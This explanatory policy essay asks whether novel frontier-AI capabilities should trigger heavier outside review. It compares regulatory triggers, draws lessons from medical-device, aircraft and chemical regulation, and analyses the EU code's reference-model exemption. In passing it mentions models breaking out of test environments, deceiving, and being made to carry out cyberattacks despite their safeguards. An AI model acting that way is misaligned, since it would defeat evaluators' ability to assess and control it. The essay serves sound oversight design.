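# Should Unprecedented AI Capabilities Automatically Trigger Heavier External Review?

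## What a novelty trigger is and how it differs from a danger threshold

A novelty trigger is a rule that requires stricter review of a product when it goes beyond anything reviewers have already assessed or anything an accepted standard covers. The regulator does not first have to show that the product is dangerous. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and chemicals use such rules, and the idea has since entered AI policy. The main alternative is a danger threshold, which requires stricter review once a product reaches a defined harmful capability, whether or not another product reached it earlier. For AI, stricter review usually means external review, which is evaluation or audit by people who do not work for the developer, whether private assessors or government bodies.

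A hypothetical company, Alder, has just finished training a model called Alder 3. In the company's own tests, the model runs an automated chemistry laboratory for nine days without help, ordering materials, directing the robots, and noticing and redesigning a failed synthesis. Outside assessors examined the previous model, Alder 2, and several competitors' models, none of which ran such a laboratory for longer than an afternoon. There is no agreed test of how much unattended laboratory work is safe. Alder 3 made only ordinary dyes, and Alder's staff saw nothing harmful. The dispute over novelty triggers is about whether the rules should let Alder release the model on the strength of its own tests or, because of the novelty alone, require it to bring in outside assessors first.

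### Frontier models and how people test them

Alder 3 is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though definitions of the frontier vary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose model or system whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed model size or amount of training compute, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology. Under either definition, a frontier model need not be unprecedented. For example, a model ten months behind the best meets the one-year definition but may do nothing reviewers have not seen before.

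Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). A developer can count it without testing the model. Learning what the model can do requires a capability evaluation, which tests its abilities, often in a hazardous field such as cyberattack or biology.

The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test. Evaluators may give the model a command line or internet access, let it produce several answers and keep the best, or use a program that makes it revise its own work. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which,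 on certain tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. If the people who assessed Alder 2 gave it poor tools, that model may have been able to run the laboratory all along, and Alder 3's apparently new capability would only reflect better testing.

### What outside reviewers do

Most outside review of frontier AI has so far consisted of testing models. Evaluators have mostly accessed models through an external interface before release, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. At Alder, evaluators would give the model laboratory tasks and record how far it got.

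An audit also examines the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors at Alder would ask who may connect the model to real equipment, whether anyone reads the logs, and whether the company's published claims are true. Charnock and Williams's team propose a deep form of this scrutiny, called embedded assessment, in which reviewers get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in the developer's offices.

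Governments can also ask to see a model early. The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can give federal agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, so officials who examine a model under it can learn about the model but cannot block its release. What they learn can still matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, considers outside assessment especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise.

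### The five parts of a novelty trigger

Anyone who drafts a novelty trigger has to settle five things: a baseline, a comparison, a default, a heavier review and an exit.

The baseline is whatever counts as known, which may be a list of assessed models, a set of accepted standards, or both. For Alder 3 it would include Alder 2 as a reference model, meaning an already assessed model that reviewers compare with a new one. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses reference models to excuse sufficiently similar models from outside evaluation. Small differences in how the baseline is defined can change whether a model counts as new. Suppose a competitor has been selling a model that can run a laboratory for months without outside examination. Alder 3 would not be the first of its kind on the market, but it would still fall outside a baseline of assessed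 models.

Next, someone has to compare the new model with the baseline. Alder 2 and Alder 3 might score the same on a written chemistry exam but differ widely on days of unattended laboratory work, so the result depends on what the rule requires people to compare and how large a gap it allows. It also depends on who makes the comparison, since Alder knows its model best but has the most to gain from finding that it resembles an old one. Timing matters too, because a company can use a model internally long before selling it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a planned public release is what triggers outside evaluation, models meant only for internal use may escape it altogether.

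The default determines what happens when the comparison fails or ends in doubt. Under a novelty trigger, Alder 3 goes to heavier review unless somebody shows that it resembles what reviewers already know, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. The usual justification is precaution, which the European code invokes by name, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data. The default can allow exceptions. Brundage and colleagues mention that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant exemptions quickly, though they add that every such mechanism has its own problems.

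Heavier review has to differ from what an ordinary model gets, or the trigger achieves nothing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the idea some content. They describe three levels of access:

- Black-box access, with minimal information about the model. Evaluators send queries and read the outputs. This might suit a minor update.
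- Grey-box access, with substantial information. Evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. This might suit a significant jump in capability.
- White-box access, with comprehensive information. Evaluators can inspect the model's internals fully and train it further. This might suit a step-change.

Reviews also differ in length. Two outside evaluators had less than a week to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, while the longest assessments in the same paper's survey took more than 20 business days. Heavier review of Alder 3 might therefore mean a month of work by chemists with white-box access. A rule can require such a review without requiring Alder to delay the release until it is finished.

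The last element is the exit, which determines when a capability stops counting as new. Once reviewers have found Alder 3's risks acceptable, it can join the baseline and serve as the reference model for Alder 4. Alternatively, a standards body can write a test for unattended laboratory work, which later models take instead. Without an exit, every model that runs a laboratory would face the heavier review indefinitely, but with a carelessly designed one, a single lenient review would exempt all the successors. Baseline entries can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should carry explicit conditions of validity and lapse when key assumptions no longer hold. If the review of Alder 3 assumed that the model could order only from a short list of suppliers, its conclusions would lapse when Alder removed the list.

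### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

People call a model unprecedented when it does something no earlier model has done, when it falls outside every accepted standard, or when it exceeds what current tests can measure. These conditions often occur together, but each can occur alone, as three imaginary competitors of Alder show.

Birch's model finds 70 of the 100 software flaws that evaluators planted in an agreed cyber test, beating the previous record of 55. An accepted standard lists the safeguards a developer needs at every score up to 100. The test can therefore measure the new capability without difficulty, and the standard covers it, even though the score is a record.

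Cedar's model runs a chemistry laboratory for nine days, six months after Alder 3 did. It breaks no record, and by then evaluators can measure the skill reliably. But no standards body has decided what level of the skill is acceptable, so the model is unprecedented only in the sense that no standard covers it.

Elm's model scores 98 per cent on the biology test that the relevant standard prescribes, as four earlier models did. The test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show that a capability is absent or distinguish one model from another. The standard formally covers Elm's model, but nobody can measure whether it is equal to the other four or well ahead of them.

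How often the trigger fires depends largely on which of these meanings the drafter chooses. Many frontier releases break records, so a rule based on records alone would fire very often. How often a rule based on standards fired would depend on how quickly standards bodies write them. A rule based on the limits of measurement would be the widest. Read literally, it would catch nearly every frontier model, including those that do nothing new, because current tests leave so much unmeasured. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that existing evaluations fail to capture the risks of using AI in new domains and for novel tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically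 only a lower bound on what the model could do.

### Danger, size and calendar triggers

Novelty is one of four common grounds for starting an outside review. The table applies all four to Alder 3, assuming that Alder trained it with 4 × 10^25 operations and that the size threshold is 10^26.

| Trigger | What starts the review | What has to exist beforehand | Result for Alder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
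| Novelty trigger | The model exceeds what reviewers have assessed or what standards cover | A record of assessed models and accepted standards | Review now |
| Danger threshold | The model reaches a defined harmful capability | A named harm and a way to test for it | No review, unless tests show, say, real help with chemical weapons |
| Size trigger | Training compute or company revenue passes a set figure | A count of operations, or company accounts | No review, because the model is below the line |
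| Calendar trigger | A date arrives | A schedule | Review at the next annual audit |

A danger threshold works only for harms that somebody has foreseen. The executive order of June 2026 uses one for cyber capabilities. Officials are to build a classified benchmark, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", open to the early government access described above. If Alder 3 is excellent at chemistry but mediocre at hacking, the order doesn't cover it, however new its chemistry capabilities are. A novelty trigger would catch it, but would also catch a model whose new capability is harmless. Once reviewers have passed a model with a worrying skill because its safeguards are good enough, later models with the same skill are no longer new, and a loosely drafted novelty trigger may let them through even though a danger threshold would still apply.

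In practice, a novelty trigger and a danger threshold are harder to tell apart when tests are weak. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had a specific danger in mind, but they acted because they could not show it was absent. If a danger threshold counts as crossed whenever nobody can rule out that it has been, it places the burden of proof where a novelty trigger does, though it still applies only to listed harms.

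Regulators have long had to decide how much evidence to require before acting, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A danger threshold requires some evidence of a particular capability before heavier review begins, whereas under a novelty trigger the lack of evidence is the reason to collect some.

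Size triggers avoid the argument about evidence by using a number that is easy to check. Brundage and colleagues explain that thresholds based on computing power, revenue or spending are more common in regulation because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. But size is only a proxy for capability. Early rules counted the computing power used in pre-training, the first long phase of a language model's training. Since then, reinforcement learning and the computing power used while a model runs have both grown in relative importance. A specialised model trained on unusual data may also be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

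Calendar triggers need no judgement about the model. Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 state law, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with it. The weakness is that a company like Alder might train and release two models between audits. In their work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose closing this gap by keeping evaluators in place continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes.

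Many proposals combine triggers. Companies that sign the European code must reassess their own safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate, for instance because a model's capabilities have materially changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with additional reviews after events such as new releases. Under that arrangement, an auditor might examine how Alder makes decisions in March, and a reviewer might examine Alder 3, a model built since then, in September.

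## How regulators treat medical devices, aircraft and chemicals that have no precedent

For about half a century, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a novelty trigger for medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for industrial chemicals. All three rules have a baseline, a comparison, a default, a heavier review and an exit, but these parts differ greatly from one rule to another.

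### Medical devices

In 1976 Congress told the FDA to sort medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Makers of class I devices follow general rules, including those on registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices are also subject to special controls, such as a performance standard, a patient registry or monitoring after sale. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to prove with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

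A device can be placed in class III because it is dangerous or because it is new. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* generally reserves the class for devices that regulators know too little about to rely on lighter controls, and that either support life or health in an important way or present a potential unreasonable risk of injury. But another subsection automatically puts any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 into class III, however harmless it looks. The main way to avoid this is to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an already marketed device that the FDA accepts for comparison.

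The law defines a new device as equivalent if it has the same intended use and technological characteristics as the predicate. A device with the same intended use but significantly different materials, design, energy source or other features can still qualify if the manufacturer shows that it is as safe and effective as a device already on the market and the differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions.

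Suppose a company invents a ring that measures dehydration through the skin. Because no similar device is on sale to serve as its predicate, the ring starts in class III alongside artificial heart valves. If there were a predicate, the company could file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), at least 90 days before it planned to start selling the ring, and wait for clearance.

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that 510(k) review compares a new device with a legally marketed one, called the predicate, whereas premarket approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. For features the two devices share, a description of specifications, materials and technology is typically enough. The FDA asks for more evidence when the differences are larger and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It also relies partly on its earlier judgement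 of the predicate, which saves work but allows small differences to add up over a chain of comparisons, a problem known as predicate creep.

If a 510(k) fails only because the manufacturer supplied too little performance data, the manufacturer can file again with more. If it fails because there is no predicate, or because the device has a new intended use or raises different safety questions, the device goes into class III and the manufacturer has to take another route.

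At first, the maker of a device with no predicate usually had to seek premarket approval or petition to reclassify the device. In 1997 Congress added a middle route, called De Novo classification. According to FDA guidance, the aim was to avoid needless spending on devices that general or special controls could make safe enough. Manufacturers still had to file a 510(k) and be turned down before they could use it. Congress removed that step in 2012, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*, so a company that finds no predicate can now apply directly.

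The ring's inventor would send the FDA a description, laboratory test results, clinical data if relevant, and the device's benefits and risks. An inventor seeking class II would also propose special controls, such as a minimum accuracy across skin tones, and explain why they were sufficient. The FDA would check for itself that no suitable predicate existed. It can reject devices whose risk is more than moderate.

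If the FDA grants the request, the company can sell the ring. As the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains, the agency also writes a classification regulation for the new device type, publishes any special controls and usually releases a summary of its evidence. The ring can then serve as a predicate, so a second company can sell a similar ring through a 510(k) if it meets the same controls. A third company, selling its ring to control drips in intensive care, would probably have a new intended use and could not use the first ring as its predicate. If the FDA refuses the first request, the ring stays in class III, and its inventor has to seek premarket approval or submit a new request with better evidence.

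The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, an agreement with industry on fees and review times, sets a target for each route.

| Route | What the manufacturer has to show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to a predicate | 90 days, for 95 per cent of submissions |
| De Novo | General or special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and benefits outweigh risks | 150 days, for 70 per cent of requests, with provision to raise the share |
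| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence, normally from well-controlled investigations, with clinical studies where appropriate | 180 days, or 320 if an advisory committee is involved, for 90 per cent of applications |

These review periods exclude time the FDA spends waiting for a manufacturer to answer its questions, and actual waits can be much longer. MedTech Dive reported that original premarket approvals took an average of about 599 days in the first half of 2026.

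The automatic default is strict, but relatively few devices are subject to its full requirements. Manufacturers filed 4,151 510(k) submissions in the 2025 fiscal year and only 69 De Novo requests, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. This is probably mainly because the comparison with existing devices is loose. A device need not be identical to its predicate, and according to FDA guidance it rarely is. A strict default can therefore send fewer products to heavier review than a milder default would, if its comparison is looser.

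### Aircraft

The FAA compares a new aircraft with written standards instead of with earlier products. A rule dating from 1967, *Special conditions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the agency to write extra requirements when its airworthiness standards are inadequate or inappropriate "because of a novel or unusual design feature". An unprecedented wing shape therefore does not trigger the rule if the existing strength tests work for it. Similarly, Birch's record-breaking model remained subject to the standard for cyber capabilities.

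The Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* describes a special condition as a regulation for one particular aircraft design. It adds to what the manufacturer must prove before the FAA certifies the aircraft. The extra requirements must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations.

In March 2003, for example, Boeing applied for a certificate for the 787-8. It planned to use lithium-ion batteries for main and auxiliary power, flight-control electronics, emergency lighting and the flight recorder's independent power supply. The battery rules at the time came from a 1965 reorganisation of the aviation code, and the FAA had extended them in 1977 and 1978 after fires and failures in nickel-cadmium batteries.

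The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explained why the existing rules fell short. Commercial aviation had little experience with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, so officials looked at problems reported by other users, including makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles. Overcharging could form unstable metallic lithium and start a self-sustaining fire. Draining some types below about 2.4 volts could permanently reduce their capacity, a loss that the crew's usual voltage checks might miss. Some types also contained flammable liquid.

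The FAA wrote nine conditions, partly by applying an existing rule on flammable fluids. It had never used that rule for aircraft batteries because the liquid in older types did not burn. Other conditions were new. Boeing had to keep cell temperatures and pressures safe even if the charging system failed, unless it could show that such a failure was extremely remote. The design had to prevent self-sustaining temperature rises, control charging automatically and disconnect the battery if it overheated or failed. Crews needed a warning when the charge of an essential battery was too low for departure, and mechanics needed instructions for testing batteries and storing spares.

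Anyone could comment on the draft. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked for a guarantee that gases would stay out of the cabin, a firmer stance against battery fires, and details of where the low-charge warning would appear. The FAA replied that the conditions or other rules already covered these points, and it issued the text unchanged.

Lithium-ion batteries later failed on two 787s, releasing flammable liquid and smoke and causing heat damage. An order on the Department of Transportation website required airlines to install battery enclosures and replace the main and auxiliary batteries and their chargers. The trigger had led to review of the right component, and the conditions had covered the right hazards, years in advance. The fault arose later, in the design or in checking it against the conditions. A novelty trigger can get a new feature examined without ensuring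 that the examination is good enough.

A feature can remain subject to special conditions for years. The 2007 conditions cover the 787 and any later model that Boeing adds to the same certificate with the same feature, but other designs need their own. The FAA had written similar conditions for the Airbus A380 in 2006. The FAA's *Special conditions* (2022) include standard wording for lithium batteries, with a blank for the relevant amendment number. In 2026 the FAA's *Special Conditions* for a modified Boeing 757 still described lithium batteries, this time non-rechargeable ones, as a "novel or unusual design feature". By then they were no longer surprising, and were novel only in the sense that the general standards did not cover them, like Cedar's laboratory model. A feature can stay novel in that sense for as long as the agency leaves the standards unchanged.

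### Chemicals

The EPA states in a notice about its paperwork that a chemical is new under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 if it does not appear on an official inventory. When the agency drew up the first inventory, companies submitted the chemicals they were already selling, and these could stay on the market without EPA review, according to LIMSWiki's *Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*. Their presence on the list was therefore not evidence that they were safe.

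A company that wants to make or import a new chemical must normally notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. The EPA asks for all available data on the chemical's identity, production volume, by-products, intended use, disposal, release into the environment and human exposure. The U.S. Code makes it national policy that manufacturers should be responsible for developing safety information, but the notice does not require a standard set of new toxicity tests, so a company that has barely studied its chemical may have little data to submit.

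Before 2016 the company could start production when the review period ran out, unless the EPA stepped in. An overworked agency could thus let a chemical through by doing nothing. A reform that year, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, reversed the default. The EPA must now make one of five determinations before production starts, as the EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* confirms:

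- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk.
- There is too little information for a reasoned evaluation.
- Without enough information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk.
- The company will make the chemical in large amounts, with substantial release into the environment or substantial human exposure.
- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

Only the last of these lets the company go ahead without restrictions. If the EPA misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must still wait.

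When the EPA lacks information about a new chemical, it does not have to ban it and can instead issue an order with whatever limits it considers necessary, such as protective equipment or a cap on volume. Notes on the 2016 amendments in the U.S. Code show that the company can begin production under such an order while still developing the information the agency wants. Once the company begins production and reports it, the EPA adds the chemical to its inventory, and other companies can generally make it without submitting their own notice.

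An order binds only the company that received it. Suppose the EPA accepts a solvent on the understanding that factories will use it in sealed machines, and another company then decides to sell it in a household spray. The solvent is already on the list, but the exposure is very different. The EPA can address such cases with a significant new use rule, which requires anyone planning a specified use to notify the agency first. Under the U.S. Code, the EPA must consider the volume produced, how the use changes the type, size and duration of exposure, and the methods of manufacture, distribution and disposal. The agency issues these rules in batches, including one that the EPA's *Recent Activities for the New Chemicals Program* dates to November 2025, which covered chemicals that had already been through the review of new substances.

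Under the law, how much review a new chemical gets also depends on signs of danger. Companies can ask for an exemption from full review if they will make only small quantities or release very little, so a small batch of an unfamiliar dye may still qualify. In December 2024 the EPA barred PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, from these exemptions, along with certain other chemicals that persist and build up in living things. Even a small batch of a new PFAS now goes to full review because of what regulators know about related chemicals.

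Manufacturing Dive reports that manufacturers complain that reviews under the reform take longer than 90 days and follow inconsistent guidelines. Both houses of Congress have released draft revisions, it reports.

### How the three rules differ

| Part of the trigger | Medical devices | Aircraft | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Devices already legally on the market | Airworthiness standards | An official inventory |
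| Comparison | Intended use and technology, against a predicate | Whether the standards suit the new feature | Whether the substance is on the list |
| Default for a new product | Class III, with no sale until the FDA decides | Ordinary standards, unless the FAA finds them inadequate | No production until the EPA makes a determination |
| Heavier review | De Novo or premarket approval | Extra requirements for the new feature | Review of available data, sometimes with an order to limit use or run tests |
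| Exit | A new class that later devices can join | A change to the general standards | A place on the inventory, subject to significant new use rules |

The manufacturer's burden of proof is heaviest for medical devices, because an unprecedented device stays in class III unless the manufacturer persuades the FDA otherwise. In aviation, FAA officials must first notice the unusual feature, decide that the existing standards do not suit it and write better ones, which the manufacturer must then prove it meets. If officials overlook the feature, the old standards continue to apply. Under the chemicals law, the company submits what it knows and the EPA must reach a conclusion, but since 2016 the company has had to wait if the EPA is late.

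The chemicals system requires the least judgement about what is new, because a company can look a substance up. But the result is crude, since a slight variant of a familiar chemical counts as new while an untested chemical from before 1976 does not. Comparing a medical device with an existing one, its predicate, is more sensible but easier to argue over, because the manufacturer proposes the predicate and makes the case that the two are similar. The FAA's judgement is the hardest to reduce to a formula, but the agency publishes draft conditions, so pilots and other outsiders can point out what officials have missed.

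The agencies also judge the results of heavier review by different standards. The FDA weighs a device's probable benefits against its risks. The EPA must ignore costs and other factors unrelated to risk when it decides whether a new chemical's risk is unreasonable. The FAA aims for the level of safety that its existing rules provide. A novelty trigger for AI would need one of these standards or a new one, because sending Alder 3 to outside assessors doesn't determine what they should accept.

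### What carries over to AI

De Novo classification is probably the most useful precedent for AI. If reviewers accepted Alder 3, they could publish their tests and the safeguards they relied on as requirements for the next laboratory model, without waiting for a standards body. Automatic class III classification included simple devices along with risky ones, and Congress took 21 years to add De Novo as a middle route. An AI rule that sent every new capability straight to the most demanding review would probably have the same problem.

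The device system is a less useful guide for general-purpose products. The FDA judges a device's safety for the users and conditions named on its label, and a device can be found equivalent to an existing one only if they share an intended use. Alder might describe its model as a research assistant, but customers could use it to write software, plan a marketing campaign or run a factory. If a harmful unlisted use is reasonably likely, a senior FDA official can require a warning on the label, but the agency can still clear the device. A warning would do little to prevent unlisted uses of a model that can perform them on request.

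Chemicals are a closer match to AI, because one substance can also end up in thousands of products. An AI version of a significant new use rule could let Alder 3 run on a closed laboratory network but require a new review before Alder connected it to outside suppliers or let it run for months. It would be difficult to list the changes that should require a review. The EPA can estimate exposure to a chemical from volume, duration and methods of use, but AI regulators have no settled equivalent, and a customer can give a model new tools in an afternoon.

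Aviation regulators can limit heavier review to the novel part of an aircraft. The 787's special conditions covered only its lithium-ion batteries, and ordinary standards applied to its other batteries. Reviewers of Alder 3 could likewise concentrate on unattended laboratory work. But a model's capabilities are harder to separate than an aircraft's parts, because training that improves a model's chemistry skills may also change how well it plans or deceives. The approach also depends on existing standards covering most of the product. Frontier AI has so few accepted standards that special conditions might have to cover most of the model.

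Speed is a harder problem. Even the FAA's battery conditions took effect more than six months after the draft was published, within a certification that had begun four years earlier. If Alder released a model every four months, a De Novo review that met its 150-day target would finish after Alder 4 was ready, even without pauses for questions. Starting earlier would help. The FDA gives manufacturers written feedback before they apply, usually within 70 days, and AI reviewers could similarly agree on tests while a model was still in training. But they would not yet know which new capabilities would appear, so some of the work would have to wait.

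AI differs most from these fields in how hard it is to measure harm. FAA officials could set conditions on temperature, pressure and voltage, and ask for safety equivalent to a level established over decades of regulation. Nobody has established such a level for a model that runs a laboratory, and a test may measure what the model can do without measuring how much harm would follow. The chemicals law is the most instructive comparison because the EPA also often has to decide with poor data. The agency's orders allow limited production while the missing studies are under way. Alder could similarly release its model to a few supervised laboratories and collect evidence before a wider release.

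That arrangement works only if the regulator can still tighten the limits when the evidence is bad. After the 787 failures, officials knew which aircraft carried the batteries and could order replacements. Alder could almost immediately restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) if it had published them.

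## The European rule: outside evaluation unless a model resembles one already assessed

The European Union already uses novelty as a trigger for outside review of frontier AI. The AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code calls for independent evaluators to test each of these models unless it closely resembles one that has already been fully assessed.

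### Which models the law covers

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what the leading general-purpose models have shown. The definition compares models with one another, without specifying a harm or a fixed score, so the threshold rises whenever the leading models improve. A model does not have to be first to qualify. If Birch breaks the record on a cyber test and a rival later matches it, both models have high-impact capabilities.

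Comparing a model with all its competitors is hard, especially before its training is complete, so Article 51 also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Alder 3, at 4 × 10^25, is well above that threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. As developers use more compute for training, the presumption will cover more models that are far less capable than the best, unless the Commission changes the threshold.

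Developers can contest the presumption under Article 52. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning, possibly during training, that a model will pass it. With the notification, they can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The most natural argument is therefore that the model is much less capable than the leading ones. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient method and gets a model that solves half as many benchmark problems as the best ones. Those results would support its case. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the model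 keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the code, not from the article, which does not mention them.

### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

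Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers who sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the rules on outside evaluation.

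Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They compare a new model with earlier ones risk by risk, so the new model can need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter makes outside evaluation the default, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. A developer can also proceed without outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

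Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for a safe reference model:

- The model was on the market before the chapter was published, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. In the second case, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must also have received the report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
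- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Because of the second condition, most reference models will probably be the developer's own, which disadvantages newcomers. A model can meet the first condition even if no outsiders have examined it. Models from before July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment, much as chemicals already on sale went straight onto the EPA's first inventory. This exemption matters less each year, because few new frontier models score as low as those of early 2025. A later model can complete the full assessment without outside evaluators if its developer could not find any.

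A new model then has to pass all three tests in Appendix 2.2:

- **Scenarios.** The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- **Scores.** On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
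- **Characteristics.** The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has grown.

Benchmark scores alone are not enough to exempt a model from outside evaluation. Even if Alder 3 did no better than Alder 2 on any benchmark, its ability to do laboratory work unattended would create a new scenario, in which someone leaves it to produce a chemical weapon. Alder would need outside evaluators for that risk.

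In the second and third tests, developers must also allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. The chapter gives no figure, but the margin may have to be large. Suppose the old and new models each solve 104 of the 200 tasks in a cyber benchmark, or 52 per cent. If the results are independent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for each score and about 5 points for the difference between them. The new model could therefore be almost 10 points better even though the scores are equal. To rule that out, the developer would need many more tasks or a new model that scored clearly lower. Yet the chapter also lets equal scores pass, and developers have to reconcile the two provisions themselves.

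The exemption also reduces scrutiny after release. Developers normally have to give some outside evaluators free access to a model on the market, to any written reasoning it produces and to the version with the fewest safeguards. For a similarly safe model, they don't have to provide this access or publish a summary of the risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk they have identified, they can also skip the six-monthly updates they otherwise send the AI Office on their most capable models.

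The developer decides for itself whether a model qualifies. It must justify the decision in its report to the AI Office, which normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. Under a 510(k), by contrast, the FDA has to accept a comparison before the manufacturer can sell the device.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Hazel signs the code and releases Hazel Large, its first model above the European threshold. Once the AI Office has the report on Large, Hazel releases two smaller models, Medium and Small, with the same safeguards. It runs all three on its own servers. Six months later it finishes Large 2. On the main cyber benchmark, Large 2 scores 70, compared with 52 for Large, 40 for Medium and 25 for Small. On tests for the other risks, Large 2 does no better than Large, and Hazel ran enough tasks to be confident of that.

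| Model | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Weapons and manipulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Outside evaluation | Outside evaluation | Outside evaluation | Hazel has no comparable reference model |
| Medium | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | It is weaker than Large and has the same safeguards |
| Small | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Same as Medium |
| Large 2 | Outside evaluation | Probably outside evaluation | Exempt | Its cyber score is 18 points higher |

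Loss of control is the difficult case for Large 2. Its scores on the tests for that risk have not risen, but a model that is much better at finding security flaws may also be better at breaking out of its test environment. That is a known difference in capabilities, so Large 2 could fail the third test. If it had scored 53 on the cyber benchmark, Hazel might have dismissed the gain as minor, although small gains can add up.

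The result could change if Hazel published Small's weights. Users could then remove the safeguards, and Samwald and colleagues list the release strategy and the ease of removing guardrails among the sources of risk. Hazel would have to show that Small posed no materially greater risk than Large even without its safeguards. However, if training Small took fewer than 10^25 operations, the chapter might not apply to it.

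Now suppose researchers find an easy way to make Large carry out sophisticated cyberattacks despite its safeguards. Large may then lose its status as a safe reference model for that risk. If it does, Medium and Small lose the basis for their exemption, and Hazel has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped, including outside evaluation. Large 2, which outsiders have tested for cyber risks, might replace Large unless the same trick works on it. The six-month rule does not require Hazel to take Medium and Small off the market in the meantime, but a separate commitment requires Hazel to restrict or withdraw a model, or add safeguards, if it no longer finds the risks acceptable.

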